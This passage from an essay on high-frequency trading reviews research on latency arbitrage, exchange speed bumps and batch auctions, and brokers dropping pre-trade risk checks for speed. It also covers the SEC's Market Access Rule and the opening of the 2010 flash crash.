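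The UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, used its legal powers to obtain all such messages from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered the 350 largest UK companies. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded while another failed. The participants could all be trying to take an offer, or some could be trying to cancel it.

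For the hundred largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Differences this small are close to the limits of the exchange's own equipment. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange put the winner's ahead.

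Races made up 22% of trading volume in these companies, and 44% when the researchers included attempts up to 3 milliseconds apart. The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five showed a loss for the winner a second later. Together, the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. For share markets worldwide, the researchers estimated about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race. The worldwide figure is the least certain of their numbers because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

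Latency arbitrage cost investors about half a basis point, or roughly 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Households saving for retirement would hardly notice this, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. But the average spread was a little over 3 basis points, and they calculate that a market without latency arbitrage would be 17% cheaper to trade in, which would be a substantial saving for a pension fund that trades billions of pounds a year.

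Six firms won 82% of the races and, because they entered so many, also made up 87% of the losers. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that winners took. Firms outside the top six had posted the rest. Many slower firms therefore continued to post offers and lost money to faster ones when news arrived, much like the slow market maker in the model. They earned back some or all of that money on ordinary trades. All of this trading was automated, however, and the message records contain no information about whether a person supervised it.

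The exchange's layout also affects where a check can survive. The researchers timed each message at the outer wall of the exchange's network, because the sender can do nothing to speed it up after that point. Behind the wall, computers called gateways examine the message and run risk checks before passing it on for trading. The gateways take time, but every trader's messages must go through them, so apart from small random differences they do not change who wins. A trading firm that ran the same checks on its own computers would lose races because of the delay. This suggests that in a fast market, the exchange is a much better place for an automated check than the individual firm.

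### Fast firms and the fastest firm

If only the order of arrival counts, a firm gains nothing from becoming faster when its rivals do the same. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, using Swedish records that name the firm behind each trade. They followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large stocks from 2010 to 2014. To estimate each firm's latency, they measured the time between somebody taking one of its standing offers and the firm sending its own order to trade immediately, and used only its fastest reactions.

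Firms outside the fastest five earned average trading revenues of 10,894 kronor a day in these stocks, or about $1,400. A place in the top five added 15,451 kronor, and first place added another 24,639, bringing the fastest firm's total to about 51,000 kronor, almost five times what firms outside the top five earned. Once the researchers took a firm's rank into account, its absolute latency made no clear difference. The fastest firms earned more overall because they got to more of the opportunities. Their revenue per krona traded was not significantly higher.

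This comparison does not prove that speed was the cause, because faster firms might simply be better run. The Stockholm exchange upgraded its colocation service, which lets traders place their computers next to the exchange's own, in 2011 and again in 2012. After the upgrades, three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell, and the trading performance of the three improved relative to that of the four. This is some evidence that speed was the cause, but the researchers treat it as only suggestive because it rests on seven firms.

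In the model, fast firms spend the whole prize on speed and only break even. Baron and colleagues, however, found that high-frequency trading firms with public accounts made profits of between 27% and 65% of trading revenue. A firm that leaves the race may therefore give up much more than in the example, where a slow firm and a fast one both end up with zero.

Still, many of the Swedish firms did not try to be the fastest. The leader's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to 10 in 2014, but the average across all the firms stayed near 25 milliseconds, more than two thousand times the leader's 2014 latency. A few firms took as long as half a second. The slower firms may make their money from better predictions, for which computing power matters more than reaction time. They had time for fairly thorough automated tests, but hardly for a person to approve each order. Their position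 was not secure, since new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market.

### What investors get from faster trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that trading has become far cheaper since computers took over. Aquilina and colleagues agree that moving from human to electronic trading brought clear improvements overall. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The microsecond race came later, so it can't account for much of the fall.

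A better argument for speed is that market makers need it too. If they can withdraw an out-of-date offer in time, they lose less to snipers and can offer narrower spreads. In the Swedish data, the fastest firms earned more on the offers they posted, which Baron and colleagues took as a sign that these firms were better at avoiding bad trades. Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan studied the 2012 Stockholm upgrade and found that the buyers were mainly market makers. Trading conditions improved across the market, even for traders without colocation.

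Heavy rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which temporarily removes the speed advantage of the firms that use them. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading costs fell during these disruptions and that market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

Both results can be right. Investors seem to benefit when market makers get faster, and to lose when a few firms can reach out-of-date offers before the market makers can cancel them. An upgrade open to all members of an exchange helps the market makers more than it helps those few firms, while a private microwave network probably does the opposite. If so, investors gained little from the last few microseconds of speed, and any firm that dropped a check to save them left the public worse off, even if the decision made sense for the firm.

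### IEX and the speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried to remove the advantage of being slightly faster. The best-known, IEX, was founded in 2012 and delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Rule 611 protected only quotes that were immediately available, so it might have excluded IEX's. But when the SEC approved IEX as a national exchange in June 2016, it interpreted "immediately" to allow delays of less than a millisecond. That interpretation covered IEX's quotes, but would not have covered those of an exchange that waited two seconds for a person.

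The delay can protect an order because IEX's own computers, which follow prices on other exchanges, can adjust certain orders without waiting. A customer can, for example, tie an order to the midpoint between the best prices in the market. When those prices change, IEX moves the order while the snipers' messages are still in the coil. The delay does not protect a market maker who has to send a cancellation, because the cancellation and the sniper's order both wait 350 microseconds and arrive in the same sequence as before.

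In August 2020 the SEC unanimously approved another order type, D-Limit, which lets IEX reprice a displayed offer when a formula predicts that the market price is about to change. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022. D-Limit automates a job that IEX's customers used to do themselves, cancelling out-of-date offers. Those customers no longer need to be as fast, but nobody has gained time to think about an individual order.

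The delay, which is IEX's selling point, has not driven it out of business. IEX reports that it handled 4.3% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, and 8.6% of trading on exchanges, since slightly more than half of all trading takes place off exchanges. Its share of exchange trading had been 6% in December 2025, according to its president, Bryan Harkins, in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a monthly briefing by a rival exchange company, noted a decline at IEX in June. Even so, these figures would be good for a ten-year-old exchange without a delay.

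They count against the simplest version of the claim, in which any venue that slows trading loses its customers. They are weaker evidence about human checks, because IEX competes on better prices, not safety, and 350 microseconds is too short for a person to use. Rule 611 has also helped the company throughout. If the SEC abolishes the rule in 2027, brokers will be able to ignore IEX's prices when they find its delay inconvenient, and its market share will then be a better test of whether customers want it.

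Other exchanges proposed delays that would favour market makers more directly, by slowing orders that take an offer but not cancellations. This asymmetric speed bump lets a market maker cancel an outdated quote before a sniper can trade on it, even if the market maker reacts slightly later. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2016, and the SEC's staff approved a revised version in October 2017. The commissioners then put the approval on hold, and the exchange withdrew the plan in 2018, the year the New York Stock Exchange's owner bought the Chicago exchange. In 2019 Cboe asked for a delay of up to four milliseconds on its EDGA exchange. The SEC rejected the request in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay would avoid discriminating unfairly between traders.

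The objection has some substance. A large investor who wants 10,000 shares often has to buy from several exchanges at once. A market maker behind a speed bump could see the order trade elsewhere and withdraw its own offer before the rest arrives, so some of the shares displayed at that price would not really be available. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf studied a Toronto venue that introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. They found that market makers there did avoid such orders, partly at the expense of market makers on venues without a delay, who were left with more of the trades that lose them money.

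NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the same group as the New York Stock Exchange, copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later. No regulator had asked it to, but it had attracted little trading. IEX's survival may owe something to its particular order types and reputation, so it doesn't necessarily mean that any exchange could do the same.

### Batch auctions and Taiwan

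Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all together at a single price. Arriving first within an interval would bring no advantage. These frequent batch auctions would resemble the New York closing auction but would take place ten times a second.

Suppose that in the earlier example the market maker's offer is 1 cent above the old value when the value jumps by 10 cents. The market maker usually has time to cancel before the auction. If it fails to, the snipers' orders all go into the same auction, and none of them can win by being earlier. If one sniper bid 5 cents above the old value, another would gain by bidding 6. They outbid each other until the price reaches the new value, 10 cents above the old one. The market maker receives that price, so the snipers make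 no profit from its failure to cancel.

Batching would also greatly reduce the speed disadvantage of running automated checks. If auctions ran every 100 milliseconds, a test that takes one millisecond would cause a firm to miss an auction only if the news came in the last millisecond before it, or about 1% of the time. In a continuous market, a firm running the same test would lose almost every race. A person who needs two seconds would still miss about twenty auctions, so human approval would require much longer intervals than anyone in this debate has proposed for large stocks. Batching might still help supervision indirectly. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that it would increase the number of shares on offer and make small flash crashes less likely. They added that continuous markets are implicitly designed for infinitely fast computers, which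 leads to stability problems when real ones fall behind.

No large stock exchange has replaced its continuous market with batch auctions of this kind. Cboe has run short auctions in Europe since 2015, with intervals of up to a tenth of a second, but they are optional and run alongside continuous trading. It later added a similar service to one of its US exchanges.

The most important change, however, sped trading up. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions throughout the trading day for many years, gradually shortening the interval between them to five seconds. On 23 March 2020, the same day that New York closed its trading floor, it switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for certain purposes, such as the open and the close. Five seconds had been just about long enough for a person to read and approve an order responding to news without losing the trade to somebody faster.

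The end of batch auctions in Taiwan does not fit easily with the view that slow markets disappear because traders leave for faster ones. No competing venue in Taiwan traded the same shares, either during the long period of batch auctions or when they ended, so investors could not take their orders to a faster exchange there. The exchange presented the change as bringing Taiwan into line with the major international markets. It may have hoped to attract foreign investors, which would be a looser form of competition, or it may have adopted the standard design simply because it was the standard.

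### Why exchanges keep selling speed

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, explain why the large exchanges have not eliminated latency arbitrage. An exchange that did so should be able to attract business if the practice makes trading 17% more expensive, but exchanges earn very little from trading itself. The average fee in the US stock market is about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side, because every exchange trades the same shares and brokers' programs can search all the exchanges for the best price.

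Selling speed is more profitable for exchanges than charging trading fees because each has a monopoly on fast access to its own market. To reach an out-of-date offer on Nasdaq quickly, a trader needs space next to Nasdaq's computers and Nasdaq's fastest data feed, and only Nasdaq sells them. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015, several times what they made from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10% a year, which is conservative by the standards of the previous decade, they would have earned $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

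In their model, each exchange chooses between continuous trading and batch auctions. While all of them choose continuous trading, each earns income from selling speed. If only one switches, it offers narrower spreads, takes all the trading, and charges a fee for the improvement, while the others earn nothing. If two or more switch, competition between them drives the fee to zero and nobody needs to buy speed any more, so all the exchanges are worse off than at the start.

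This is another prisoner's dilemma, but self-interest and the public interest line up differently than they did for firms A and B. Those firms would both have kept their checks if they could have trusted each other. Here, each exchange acting alone would gain by ending the race, and the race continues because they all hold back from doing so. They can do this without a secret agreement, as long as each expects the others to copy it soon after it switches.

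An exchange will hold back if

r · Π ≤ F

where Π is the yearly profit from being the only one to switch, F is the exchange's present yearly income from speed, and r is the part of its future, measured in today's money, that passes before rivals copy it. Suppose the prize from latency arbitrage is $100 million a year, and three exchanges sell speed to six fast trading firms. The model limits the exchanges' combined share of the prize to 30%, or about $10 million each, because the trading firms can threaten to take their business elsewhere. A lone exchange with batch auctions would earn at least five-sixths of the prize, about $83 million. If rivals needed a year to copy it and money lost 5% of its value each year, r would be a little under 5%. The exchange would compare about $4 million with $10 million and do nothing. With a head start of three years, r would be nearly 14%, and switching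 would win by about $11 million to $10 million.

Because the balance can be this close, Budish, Lee and Shim conclude that a regulator could get exchanges to adopt batch auctions without ordering them to, either by giving the first adopter a modest period of exclusivity or by making entry cheaper or less risky. In 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said she was "wary of prescriptive regulation" on trading speed but open to competitive solutions such as frequent batch auctions. The SEC has not offered any exchange such a period of exclusivity since.

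IEX fits the theory only partly. The theory predicts that a lone exchange that solved the problem would capture the whole market, and IEX has 4.3% of it. But IEX's delay protects only some types of order, and brokers choose exchanges for many reasons that the theory leaves out. The data on fees and revenues are more convincing than this prediction.

Even so, the argument implies that competition between traders is only part of the reason slow checks disappeared. A firm that drops a test to save ten microseconds is responding to its rivals, but the ten microseconds matter only because the exchange processes messages one by one, and the exchange makes money from that arrangement. A lack of effective competition between exchanges therefore helps to explain why the race continues. Repealing Rule 611 could strengthen the exchanges' position, because a new exchange with batch auctions would depend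 on brokers finding and using its better prices, and they would no longer have a rule that pushes them to do so.

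## 2005 to 2011: brokers drop automated checks to save time

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund or trading firm that isn't a broker must send its orders under a broker's identity, and the broker is legally responsible for all of them. If the customer can't pay for what it buys, the broker has to. Brokers therefore had a reason of their own to check customers' orders, and people originally did the checking. The Chicago Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, describes in *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) how customers telephoned their orders in until the early 2000s and several people handled each one. Any of them who knew the current price could spot a likely mistake.

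When trading became electronic, brokers replaced human checks with automated ones, and from about 2005 some brokers let their fastest customers skip the automated checks. This is a better test of whether competitive pressure removes checks than the end of the specialist, which most people in the market wanted and which did little measurable harm. The brokers' checks took a fraction of a millisecond, everybody knew what they were for, and a customer who disliked them could move to another broker.

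### Three routes to an exchange

Under ordinary direct market access, the customer's order passes through the broker's trading system, which checks it and sends it on. The research firm Aite estimated that such a connection took 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite: Naked Access Ready for Reform*.

With filtered sponsored access, an order bypasses the broker's main system and travels to the exchange under the broker's identity, passing through a separate set of tests on the way. Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives average delays of 450 microseconds for the network, 125 for the tests and 85 for the exchange's gateway. A single test took 5 to 10 microseconds, so the 125 microseconds covered a dozen or more tests. Unfiltered access uses the same route without the tests.

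| Route | Where the broker tests the order | Approximate delay, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct access | In its own trading system | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Filtered sponsored access | On a separate system along the way | 660 |
| Unfiltered access | Nowhere | 535 |

The comparison is rough, because the two sources may not have measured the same part of an order's route. Even so, most of the time saved came from avoiding the broker's main system, which a customer could do while keeping the tests. Dropping the tests saved only another 125 microseconds. A delay of that length was a large handicap in races like those in London, which firms often won by 5 to 10 microseconds, though an ordinary investor would never notice it.

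Unfiltered access also weakened human supervision by brokers, and could remove it along with the automated checks. When it adopted its rule on the subject, the SEC (2010) wrote that a broker without pre-trade checks could be unaware of what was trading under its name and have "no mechanism to control it". Exchanges reported completed trades to brokers, but some did so hours later or only at the end of the day.

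The SEC cites an estimate that unfiltered access accounted for 38% of the daily volume in US shares. According to another estimate, high-frequency trading made up about 70% of volume in 2009. If both estimates are right, and high-frequency traders were the main users of unfiltered access, about half of their trading reached the exchanges unchecked. Both estimates are rough, but even a much lower share would have been a large amount of trading.

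Most brokers probably kept their automated checks, and the few that dropped them served the fastest customers. The SEC expected most of the roughly 1,375 brokers under its rule to comply with few changes, and industry participants told its staff that very few small brokers, if any, gave customers unfiltered access.

### What people knew about the danger

In September 2009 Robert Colby, a former deputy director of the SEC division that oversees trading, warned in a speech that customers with unfiltered access could make hundreds of thousands of trades, worth billions of dollars, if two minutes passed before their broker learned of the trades. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) reports the speech and several accidents that had already happened.

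The SEC gave a smaller example, in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Because each order is worth only $6,000, the broker needs a limit on the customer's running total to stop them. If that limit were $10 million (a figure chosen here for illustration), the system would start rejecting orders after about 1,670, less than two seconds in.

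The clearest case of a firm removing a check for speed is MF Global, a futures broker that had removed trading limits to make trading faster. In February 2008 one of its traders lost the firm $141.5 million in trades made outside normal hours, on a terminal meant for major customers. Unfiltered access in the stock market continued for more than three years after this loss.

On 30 September 2008, shortly before the close, one market participant sent many erroneous orders in Google shares. The price fell by 93% at one point, and exchanges cancelled many trades. In 2009 Southwest Securities, a Texas broker, reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. The exchange had sent alerts during the day, but Southwest did not act on them in time. On 4 January 2010 erroneous trades drove shares of Rambus, a chip designer, down by about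 35%, and exchanges again cancelled trades.

It isn't clear that the Google or Rambus orders came through unfiltered access, so these two accidents mainly show how much damage bad orders could do. Southwest is more relevant, because its staff had a warning and still reacted too slowly. The Chicago Fed also repeats a story told by the head of Eurex, a European exchange, about a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003. An employee who had nothing to do with algorithms had switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent.

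### Why brokers went along

Some brokers refused to offer unfiltered access because they considered it too risky. The SEC warned that without a rule, these brokers could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it too. This closely resembles the argument about AI companies, but it comes from a regulator and concerns a specific check. The SEC was making a forecast and didn't name any broker that had given in. The brokers that refused were still in business in 2010, presumably because most customers did not need to save the last 125 microseconds.

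An estimate by the TABB Group, another research firm, suggests that the average pressure was modest. A-Team Insight quotes the firm as saying that a broker 5 milliseconds behind its rivals could lose at least 1% of its orders, worth $4 million in revenue for each millisecond. At that rate, 125 microseconds of tests would cost a broker about $500,000. But some customers mattered much more than the average one. One high-frequency firm traded more than 2 billion shares on one day in October 2008, over a tenth of all US volume. Exchanges also gave better prices to brokers with higher volume, so losing such a customer could make trading more expensive for the broker's other customers.

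Customers had reasons besides speed for wanting a direct route, including lower commissions and keeping their strategies confidential. Filtered access also offered much of this, so speed is the best explanation for why brokers went on to drop the checks.

Brokers also bore only part of the risk. Clearing houses, which settle trades, keep a common fund that members pay into in case one of them fails, and some could demand more from the surviving members if the fund ran out. A broker that dropped its automated checks kept the extra commissions, but if a disaster bankrupted it, its competitors helped cover the losses. Firms A and B in the first section ignored the $3 million because of the same gap in incentives.

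### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

In more than 30 interviews, Chicago Fed researchers asked technology vendors, trading firms, brokers, exchanges and clearing houses about their controls. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others in order to reduce latency.

This is some of the best evidence that competition was the cause, because the same managers, with the same attitude to risk, kept more checks on some strategies and removed checks from others where they wanted speed. Comparing cautious firms with reckless ones would be weaker evidence, since those firms might differ in many other ways. A few firms also changed their programs quickly, adjusting old code to get a new strategy trading within minutes.

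*How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2011) summarises interviews with five exchanges. Staff at one said that a number of firms trading their own money had no pre-trade checks and relied on the exchange's. All five exchanges limited order size and message rate, but only one had a credit limit. Staff at another exchange asked how they could know whether a firm that had sold $1 trillion of shares there had bought the same amount elsewhere.

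One exchange let market makers set their own limits, and most set them too high to give any protection. Staff at another exchange considered credit risk the clearing house's concern. Technology vendors said that some brokers who guarantee customers' trades might set no limits for customers with direct access, "in the race to get more business".

Runaway programs were more common than the researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the firms trading their own money, two of the four brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one. One firm added pre-trade checks after its first runaway program, without waiting for a rule. It then had a second, because its fix for the first had introduced a new bug. The firm's decision to add checks is evidence against the view that only regulators bring checks back, but this is a single firm, and its new checks didn't prevent the second accident.

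*How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012) covers only five brokers. The interviewees were describing their own conduct, so they had a reason to make it sound better than it was. The Chicago Fed published the paper unedited, and the main findings use words like "most" and "a few" without giving numbers. The vendors' remark about brokers is second-hand. The results also mix stock trading with futures trading, which the SEC does not regulate.

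Participants at every level said they were looking to regulators to set best practices and monitor whether firms followed them, which is what firms in a prisoner's dilemma would want.

### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC published its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash. All five commissioners voted on 3 November to adopt Rule 15c3-5, also called the Market Access Rule, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported that day. Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011, and its limits on credit and capital applied from 30 November.

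| Paragraph | What it does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Defines market access, which includes a broker's trading for itself as well as for customers |
| (b) | Requires a written, "reasonably designed" system of controls and supervision |
| (c)(1)(i) | Requires the system to reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a preset capital limit |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Requires it to reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, alone or over a short period, and apparent duplicates |
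| (c)(2) | Requires it to block orders that break trading rules or that the customer may not place, to admit only authorised users, and to send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades |
| (d) | Gives the broker direct and exclusive control of the system |
| (e) | Requires a review at least once a year and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |
| (f) | Lets the SEC grant exemptions |

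The credit and capital limits apply when orders are sent, because a fast program may send thousands more before the resulting trades are reported. If a strategy normally completes only a small share of its orders, the broker may count those orders at less than their full value, as long as it keeps testing whether the discount is accurate.

Under paragraph (d), brokers could no longer accept a customer's word that it had adequate controls. A broker may buy software from an independent vendor or use an exchange's tools, but it may not use the customer's own software, because the customer would then be policing itself. Only the broker can decide to raise a limit during the day. It may assign some of the regulatory checks in (c)(2) to another broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible for them.

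The rule restored the automated tests and some supervision, but it doesn't require a person to approve any order. The SEC believed that effective financial controls in such fast markets had to be automated and run before the trade. People set the limits, watch the system and read the reports.

### Objections to the rule

The SEC received 47 comment letters. Nearly all supported the aim, but many objected to the cost. The SEC estimated that the brokers would spend about $114 million on setting up the controls and $113 million a year on running them, or a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. Firms that gave their own figures estimated that the technology would cost between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC's average is lower partly because it includes many brokers that already had most of the controls.

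One commenter objected that the delay caused by the tests would make the algorithms of some small trading firms useless. Small brokers had used sponsored access to pool their volume and qualify for lower exchange fees, and several commenters expected the rule to drive these brokers out of business. The SEC acknowledged that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity and raise brokers' trading costs, and that some small brokers might merge, but it considered the rule justified despite these effects.

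On the day the credit limits took effect, Adam Afshar, who ran the automated investment firm Hyde Park Global Investments, said the rule could create a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slower, Markets Media reported. The rule also requires tests on brokers' own trading, but a firm that became a broker could choose and tune the tests itself. One commenter expected some trading firms to register as brokers for that reason.

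Several commenters wanted exchanges to run the tests, which would have delayed everybody on an exchange equally. But each exchange sees only its own orders. In the SEC's example, a customer with a credit limit of $1 million trades on five exchanges. If the exchanges enforce the limit separately, each can allow only $200,000, even when the customer has no orders anywhere else. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tests but kept brokers responsible, since a broker can add up a customer's orders across all the exchanges it connects to.

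### What happened to trading costs

In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested the prediction that the rule would make trading more expensive. They compared 120 US stocks, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, in the two months before and the two months after 30 November 2011, when the credit and capital limits began. They adjusted for each stock's price, volatility and trading volume, and for the general trend.

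They found that the tests slowed trading and drove some strategies out of the market. The number of quotes fell by about 24% and the number of trades by about 15%. The share of trades that hit a new quote 100 to 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took longer than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers also reacted sooner to trades on other exchanges. The share of their cancellations and price changes on Nasdaq that came within 3 milliseconds of such a trade rose by 1.1 points.

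Trading became cheaper, contrary to what the SEC had expected. In the five seconds after a trade, prices moved against market makers by about half a basis point less than before, or roughly 14% less. Investors who wanted to trade immediately paid 0.4 basis points less, down about 6% from an average of 6.7, which saved them about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. Market makers did not become more profitable, so the people trading with them received the whole benefit.

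A before-and-after comparison can easily include the effects of other changes that winter. The study's *Internet Appendix* therefore repeats the test for the same months a year later and finds no similar effect. It also compares the 80 medium and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. Trading costs fell in Canada too, but only about a third as much. These checks make it unlikely that the season or a general calming of markets explains the result.

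The costs did not fall in July 2011, when most of the rule took effect and unfiltered access officially ended. Brokers may have adapted before the deadline, or the credit and capital tests may have caused most of the delay. Either way, the benefit came from the November provision, not from the rule as a whole.

The rule covered nearly everybody, but it helped market makers against snipers, probably because the new tests delayed snipers' orders more than market makers' cancellations. A cancellation uses no credit, so a broker has no need to test it against a credit limit. An equal delay would have left the order of arrival unchanged. If this explanation is right, the rule worked a little like the asymmetric speed bump that the SEC later refused to allow on Cboe's EDGA exchange.

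The study measured trading costs, not accidents, so it doesn't show whether the tests stopped any runaway programs. But it is evidence against the objection that investors would pay for the delay. Some traders had gained from skipping the tests, and this had apparently raised other investors' trading costs, even on days when nothing went wrong.

### Faster checks

Once every broker had to run tests, brokers could still compete by running them faster. Ordinary software copies an order message into memory, reads it, and typically compares it with one limit after another. Trading firms and their suppliers moved the tests to chips called field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits an engineer can configure for a single task. Such a chip can read the price and size while the rest of the message is still arriving and compare them with several limits at once.

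Soon after the rule, Lime Brokerage, a broker for high-speed traders, launched a service that it said met the requirements and added less than 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in each direction, according to Markets Media's *Speed Paramount*. That is about one five-hundredth of the earlier 125-microsecond average. The figure is the seller's own and may not cover the same tests as the average. But the equipment is now well over ten years old, so the fastest checks in 2026 probably take no longer. When races are won by 5 to 10 microseconds, a delay of 250 nanoseconds would rarely change the winner.

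The rule probably helped cause this. While unfiltered access was legal, a fast customer had little reason to pay for a better test, because it could trade without one. Once tests were required, customers had reason to pay for the fastest legal one, and engineers removed most of the conflict between speed and safety that had led brokers to drop the tests. Engineers cannot make a comparable improvement to a human check when a person needs two seconds to read an order.

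Brokers can also save time by checking orders less thoroughly. In 2012 the Chicago Fed noted that some advertised how quickly they checked orders, and warned that others might loosen their checks to keep up. The Market Access Rule's requirement that checks be "reasonably designed" leaves room for this, since a broker can set a limit so high that it never stops anything. Bashur and Eckert (2021) complain in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* that brokers have had to piece together what the rule demands from guidance and enforcement cases, the first of which concerned Knight Capital. Fines under the rule totaled about $80 million in its first ten years, less than the SEC expected the industry to spend on compliance in one year.

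## 6 May 2010: the flash crash

When US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the SEC had proposed its rule against unfiltered access but had not yet adopted it. The trade that regulators later blamed for starting the collapse would probably have passed the checks the rule required. It consisted of many small orders from a customer that could afford them, and it went to a futures exchange that already checked every order for price and size.

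The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 18 May and a final report on 30 September. The final report is still the official account, and *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

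The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Firms built the straight cable and the microwave links to trade the E-mini against SPY, a fund whose shares trade in New York and follow the same index. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled investors, and by 2:00 pm in New York the Dow had lost 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to the SEC.

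At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell & Reed, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

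High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. After building a position of about 3,300 contracts, they began to sell as well. Other firms bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares against them, which spread the selling to New York. By 2:45 few investors wanted to buy, and high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. In about fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but their net holdings rose by only about 200.

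| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts among themselves, and the E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses trading, with bids left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day |
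| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 2:55:32 | A large Vanguard fund trades at 15 cents |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The second collapse came while the futures were already recovering. It hit individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. The best bid for Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and for a moment people were buying the share at both prices. Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund had fallen with the market and was rising with it again when its bids vanished, ten minutes after the futures had started to recover.

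The one-cent prices came from stub quotes. Some market makers had to quote a price at all times, and those who didn't want to trade could bid one cent to meet the rule. Sell orders don't normally reach such low bids, but that afternoon they did in more than 200 securities. Some sellers had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In the stock market, many of these became orders to sell at any price, so someone who meant to sell Accenture at $35 could have sold it for a cent. CME set a minimum price for every stop-loss order, by default three index points below its trigger price.

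The second collapse did not reach most securities. According to the CFTC and SEC, about 86% had lows less than 10% away from their 2:40 price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them. About 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds.

### A seller that follows volume

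A program that limits itself to 9% of the volume sounds cautious. But volume counts every resale of the same contract, so it can rise without any new investor wanting to buy. In an example with invented numbers, investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and intermediaries resell each contract from the program *k* times before an investor keeps it. If S_t is the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, and V_t is the total volume in that minute, then

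S_t = 0.09 · V_{t−1}

V_t = 20,000 + (1 + k) · S_t

The program's sale adds one contract to the volume, and the resales add another *k*. All of this added volume makes the program sell more a minute later.

| Resales of each contract (*k*) | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,733 | About 20 minutes |
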